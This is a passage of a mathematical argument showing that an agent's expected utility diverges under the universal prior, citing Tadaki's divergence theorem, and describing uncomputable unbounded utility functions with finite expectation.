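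It holds for the same paper's example prior, which gives program number i a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁱ. If the policy is computable, a program can print the agent's perceptions by storing i and simulating the environment. Such a program needs at most about 2 log₂ i bits plus a constant, so each contribution is at most a constant times 2⁻ⁱ(2 log₂ i + c), and their sum converges. But these weights fall far faster than the universal prior's. A 20-bit program has a number around a million, so its weight is roughly 2^−1,000,000 instead of 2⁻²⁰.

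Under the universal prior the claim is false. Tadaki (2008), in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability*, proves that the sum of K(s) × 2^−K(s) over all finite strings s diverges, where K(s) is the complexity of s. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the sum has a finite value, no larger than some whole number d. Then the numbers r(s) = K(s) × 2^−K(s)/d add up to at most 1.
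2. A program can approximate r(s) from below. As it finds shorter programs that print s, its estimate of K(s) falls and its estimate of r(s) never does.
3. The weights 2^−K(s) are universal, which means that they are at least a constant fraction of any weights that a program can approximate in this way. So there is a constant c for which r(s) is at most c × 2^−K(s), for every s.
4. It follows that K(s) is at most cd for every string. But there are only finitely many programs of any given length, so complexity has no upper limit.

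This applies to the agent because, for each string s, there is an environment that replays the agent's past perceptions, shows s with a mark at the end, and then shows blanks forever. The complexity of the resulting perceptions differs from K(s) by at most a constant, and the environment's weight is at least a constant times 2^−K(s). The contributions therefore sum to infinity, and every policy has an expected utility of plus infinity.

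Tadaki's theorem also covers slower functions of complexity, such as its logarithm rounded down, so taking the logarithm does not rescue the example.

Some unbounded utility functions do have a finite expectation under the universal prior. To define one, we list all possible outcomes and, for each k, mark the point in the list after which the remaining outcomes have a total weight below 1/2ᵏ. The utility of an outcome is the number of marked points that come before it. This utility has no upper limit, but its expectation is the sum of the weights beyond each point, which is less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. By de Blanc's theorem, no program can compute this function. The function also depends entirely on the order of the list, since it values an outcome only for coming late in it, even though its expectation doesn't depend on the order of summation.
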